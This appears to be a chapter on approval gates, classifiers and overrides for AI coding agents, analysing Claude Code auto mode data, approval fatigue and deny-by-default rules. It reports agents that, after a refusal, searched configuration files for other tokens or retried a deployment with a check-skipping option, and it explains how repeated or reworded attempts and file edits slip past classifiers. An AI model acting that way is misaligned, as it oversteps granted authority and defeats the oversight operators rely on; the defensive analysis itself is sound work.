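OpenAI advises companies to defer a legitimate task that exceeds its scope by pausing it and asking for approval. Under the AEGIS Initiative's rules, the gateway would instead deny the renewal, and the agent would have to formally request a wider scope. OpenAI also wants operators to know what evidence would justify an exception to a refusal. Such an exception fits the rule if the evidence shows that the condition holds after all, for example that the manager may sign contracts, but not if it shows only that the work is urgent.

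Approval is a precondition only if withholding it stops the action. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes building a queue that was supposed to hold an agent's actions until a person approved them. An audit found that some scripts let actions through when a component was missing, and that commands could run without the validation the queue was meant to enforce. Jarmak recommends tracing a proposed action through to its result and deliberately causing the failures the gate should handle. The online shop could have its manager reject one harmless test deployment and leave another unanswered, then check that neither reached the servers.

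### How well people review an agent's requests

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that the figure had risen to 97 per cent. A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands, but people who see many prompts may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

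To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action. The published totals imply this breakdown:

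| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89 per cent. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

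The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer or release manager would. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

A deployment request may get more attention than these prompts did. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The high rejection rate suggests that people read the plans, though it doesn't prove that they reject the right ones. Like a plan, a deployment request covers a whole piece of work and arrives once. The shop should therefore ask its manager about the deployment as a whole, not about each command in it.

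Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62 per cent of users have either tried that mode or told it to stop asking about shell commands. Many users have written standing rules that allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost any command.

### A classifier in place of a person

Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. In this mode, the classifier takes over most of the user's approvals. Claude Code handles each action as follows:

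1. It allows tools that only read or search, and actions that the user's narrower rules already permit.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue its case, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. A fast filter flags anything that looks suspicious, and a slower step reconsiders what the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both arrangements:

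| Test | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower step greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

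In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't authorised it to overwrite the code's history. The classifier was fairly good at assessing risk but worse at assessing authority, which human approval is meant to settle.

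Later tests gave better results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it, cutting its miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12 to 7 per cent. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models in auto mode through planted instructions succeeded. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without the classifier, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. In a much harsher test on 128 ambiguous scenarios, described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode as a whole missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have blocked. Many risky changes never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing files.

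A classifier can safely join the rule as an extra condition. If K is true when the classifier allows the deployment, the rule becomes:

grant = H ∧ K ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ

Adding K can cause more refusals but never more grants, so its misses do not weaken the other checks. But if K replaces H, a miss can put code that nobody authorised on the shop's servers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. OpenAI similarly says that review models should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

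Auto mode has one feature that resembles the strict rule. Its classifier is designed never to approve a category of actions called "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. The user can still carry out such an action by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand.

### When nobody is there to answer

An agent that works overnight may need an approval while everyone is asleep. Under the AEGIS Initiative's rules, a referral that nobody answers in time is denied. The gateway must not retry the referral or decide it automatically, and it logs the timeout like any other decision.

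After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval. In headless mode, where scripts run Claude and it can't ask the user questions, the program ends the process instead. This fails closed but loses any unfinished work, so it would be a poor way to stop in the middle of a production change.

The simplest remedy is for the agent to finish its unattended work before it needs approval. According to Anthropic, the company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and people review their finished pull requests in the morning. The shop's agent could likewise write and test the checkout fix by 2 a.m. and request the deployment at 9 a.m., when the manager would be at her desk. The gateway would then check the facts as they stood at that time.

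### What to tell a refused agent

Sharma and Grossman expect agents to meet refusals in normal use, so AC4A lets users choose how an agent should respond.

| Mode | What happens after a refusal | Who grants the missing permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the permission it needs | The user |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way to avoid the forbidden resource, or asks how to proceed | Nobody, unless the user decides to |
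| Infer | A language model drafts the missing permission | The user, by confirming the draft |
| YOLO | A language model drafts the permission and activates it, and the agent tries again | The software |

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure when users also write the permissions themselves. In Infer and YOLO, an attacker could plant instructions that influence the model drafting the permission. Infer lets the user catch this if they read the draft. YOLO gives no protection beyond a log and in effect lets the agent authorise its own escalation.

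Skip also needs care, because an agent may treat a bypass as a reasonable alternative. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. In another case, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Both agents had learned only that a command had failed, and they looked for a way to make it work.

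A refusal should therefore name the forbidden result as well as the failed command. For the checkout fix, the gateway's message could state that the agent may not change the production servers by any route, that the audit channel is down, and that an operator has received an alert. It could add that the agent may continue testing in its sandbox. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get around the block. A misled agent may ignore such instructions, so the other routes to production need their own checks.

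### When refusals repeat

AEGIS Initiative calls for a review when the gateway keeps refusing the same agent or the same kind of task. One reason is that repeated attempts can defeat a check that sometimes errs. If a classifier misses 17 per cent of bad actions and its errors are independent, an agent has a 43 per cent chance of getting one through in three attempts and about a 98 per cent chance in 20. Real errors are probably not independent, since the classifier may classify the same action the same way, but an agent can vary its request. A precondition such as a working audit channel is less vulnerable, because rewording a request does not repair a broken channel.

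A long series of refusals is unlikely to consist only of false alarms. If 0.4 per cent of harmless actions trigger false alarms, an agent would need to take about 5,000 harmless actions to be refused 20 times. If the errors were independent, the chance of three harmless actions in a row being refused would be about 1 in 16 million. But false alarms do cluster when an agent repeats the same harmless step, so a person needs to review the refusals before blaming the agent.

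A single refusal is much weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the company Gusto include a classifier denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, about 10 per cent of sessions would include a denial even if each consisted of only 26 harmless actions.

The reasons in the log help distinguish the possible causes. If every agent fails on the audit channel, the operator should examine the channel. If several agents fail on the same task, the policy may be too narrow. If one agent fails on many unrelated tasks, it may have bad instructions, or an attacker may be influencing it.

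### Emergency override

An emergency override lets an authorised person bypass a refusal and leaves a record of it. The NIST catalogue of safeguards includes an optional "audited override" of automated access control for situations such as a threat to human life. An organisation that adopts it defines the conditions for using it and the roles that may use it.

AEGIS also allows overrides through emergency capabilities, which stay available in its safe mode when the policies are corrupt. Tannenbaum's specification does not list these capabilities or their permitted users. A corrupt capability registry also triggers safe mode. The gateway can't then rely on that registry to identify the emergency capabilities, so it needs a separate, protected list. The AEGIS Initiative's constitution requires a snapshot of the system's state, including the authority and limits in force, upon any "administrative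 override".

Whether an override refutes the rule depends on how the company builds it. If the on-call engineer can bypass any refusal by declaring an emergency, her word replaces the failed precondition. The alternative is a separate grant with conditions E₁ to Eₘ of its own:

grant = (H ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) ∨ (E₁ ∧ … ∧ Eₘ)

For the online shop, the emergency conditions could be these:

- A named person invokes the override with a credential that no agent can reach.
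- The action is on a short list, such as taking the checkout page offline.
- A second path records the action durably before it starts.
- The permission expires within an hour, and someone who did not use it reviews the case the next day.

If any of these fails, the gateway refuses the override too. This design is still deny-by-default, because every action needs a grant whose conditions all hold. But it conflicts with the AEGIS Initiative's stronger claim that the same four preconditions apply to all actions, unless the emergency grant includes all four. For example, the second recording path could satisfy the audit condition, but an override with no record could not.

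The greater danger is that people start using the override for ordinary work. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examines a hospital patient-record system that let staff open a record by exception when the normal rules did not allow it. Staff used the exceptions so often and so widely that they were no longer exceptional. The log became too large to audit properly, so the main safeguard on the override stopped working.

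This evidence is old and concerns people, not agents. Hospitals also have a stronger reason than most companies to keep exceptions easy, because a doctor without a patient's record may make a fatal mistake. But the same thing could happen wherever the normal rules block work that people need to do every day. The shop's manager can investigate each use of the override if engineers use it once a quarter. But if they use it every afternoon to restore the old checkout page, the shop should create an ordinary grant for that job, with a rollback approved in advance.

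### Too few people to approve

Human approval also takes staff time. MeriTalk (2026) reports that US officials disagreed about this at a conference in Washington on 21 October. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would give AI tools minimal privileges, monitor them continuously, and let them do the work and report back. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop.

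The staff time needed depends heavily on what the person has to approve. The agents that Malik and colleagues studied at Microsoft carried out about 450 operations a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take 15 hours of staff time a day. If 2 per cent were escalations, reviewing only those would take an hour and a half, even at ten minutes each. A person could then decide on every escalation without being involved at every step, which would address much of Rojas's concern and perhaps Phogat's.

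Rojas's approach is weakest for irreversible actions, because monitoring may not reveal a database deletion until the data is gone. Phogat's approach depends on whether the person in the loop can do the job. Jarmak cites a 2022 study in which Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers. Green concluded that people generally could not perform the role the policies gave them.

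The strict rule handles a missing approver better than an overworked one. If nobody approves, H is false and the gateway refuses, so the shortage shows up as blocked work. But H is still true when a tired manager approves 60 requests without reading them, and the gateway cannot distinguish those approvals from careful ones.

### Widening authority on the record

Jarmak proposes reducing the number of approvals one class of action at a time. A good record of restarting services would count towards more freedom to restart services, but not to deploy code. The team records every proposal, including those that people reject or leave unanswered, along with any changes the reviewer made and what happened afterwards. It decides in advance what increase in failures would rule out more autonomy. If the evidence is good enough, the team widens the agent's authority for that class by one step.

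The approval rate is a poor basis for widening an agent's authority. One practitioner has suggested doing so once people approve about 95 per cent of its proposals without changes, but Jarmak points out that no measurement supports that figure. Claude Code's permission prompts have a 97 per cent approval rate, which would meet that threshold, yet the testers in Anthropic's study approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. Reviewers may also approve every proposal only after correcting it, and an unsupervised agent would then repeat the errors. Jarmak therefore wants teams to track later reversals and incidents too. If more proposals are approved unchanged while rollbacks also increase, the reviewers may have become less careful.

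After n proposals without a failure, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, provided that the cases are independent and conditions stay the same. Sixty restarts without a failure would put the limit at about 5 per cent. A new model or a new set of instructions requires a new estimate, because the old record comes from a different system.

Jarmak would permanently require human approval for some irreversible actions and some that could cause widespread harm. Failures in these classes may be so rare and damaging that a company could never safely collect enough cases. Jarmak bases this proposal on only one practitioner's article and one controlled study, which found that people were reluctant to adopt more automation when they did not understand how an agent behaved.

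Widening authority in this way is compatible with deny-by-default because the company removes H from the conditions for one class of action in advance and on the record, rather than waiving it for a request that has just failed. The AEGIS Initiative's constitution allows less widening, since it always requires explicit approval for work outside the sandbox. Under that rule, the shop could let its agent run more kinds of tests unattended, but the release manager would still have to approve every checkout deployment, however well the agent had performed.
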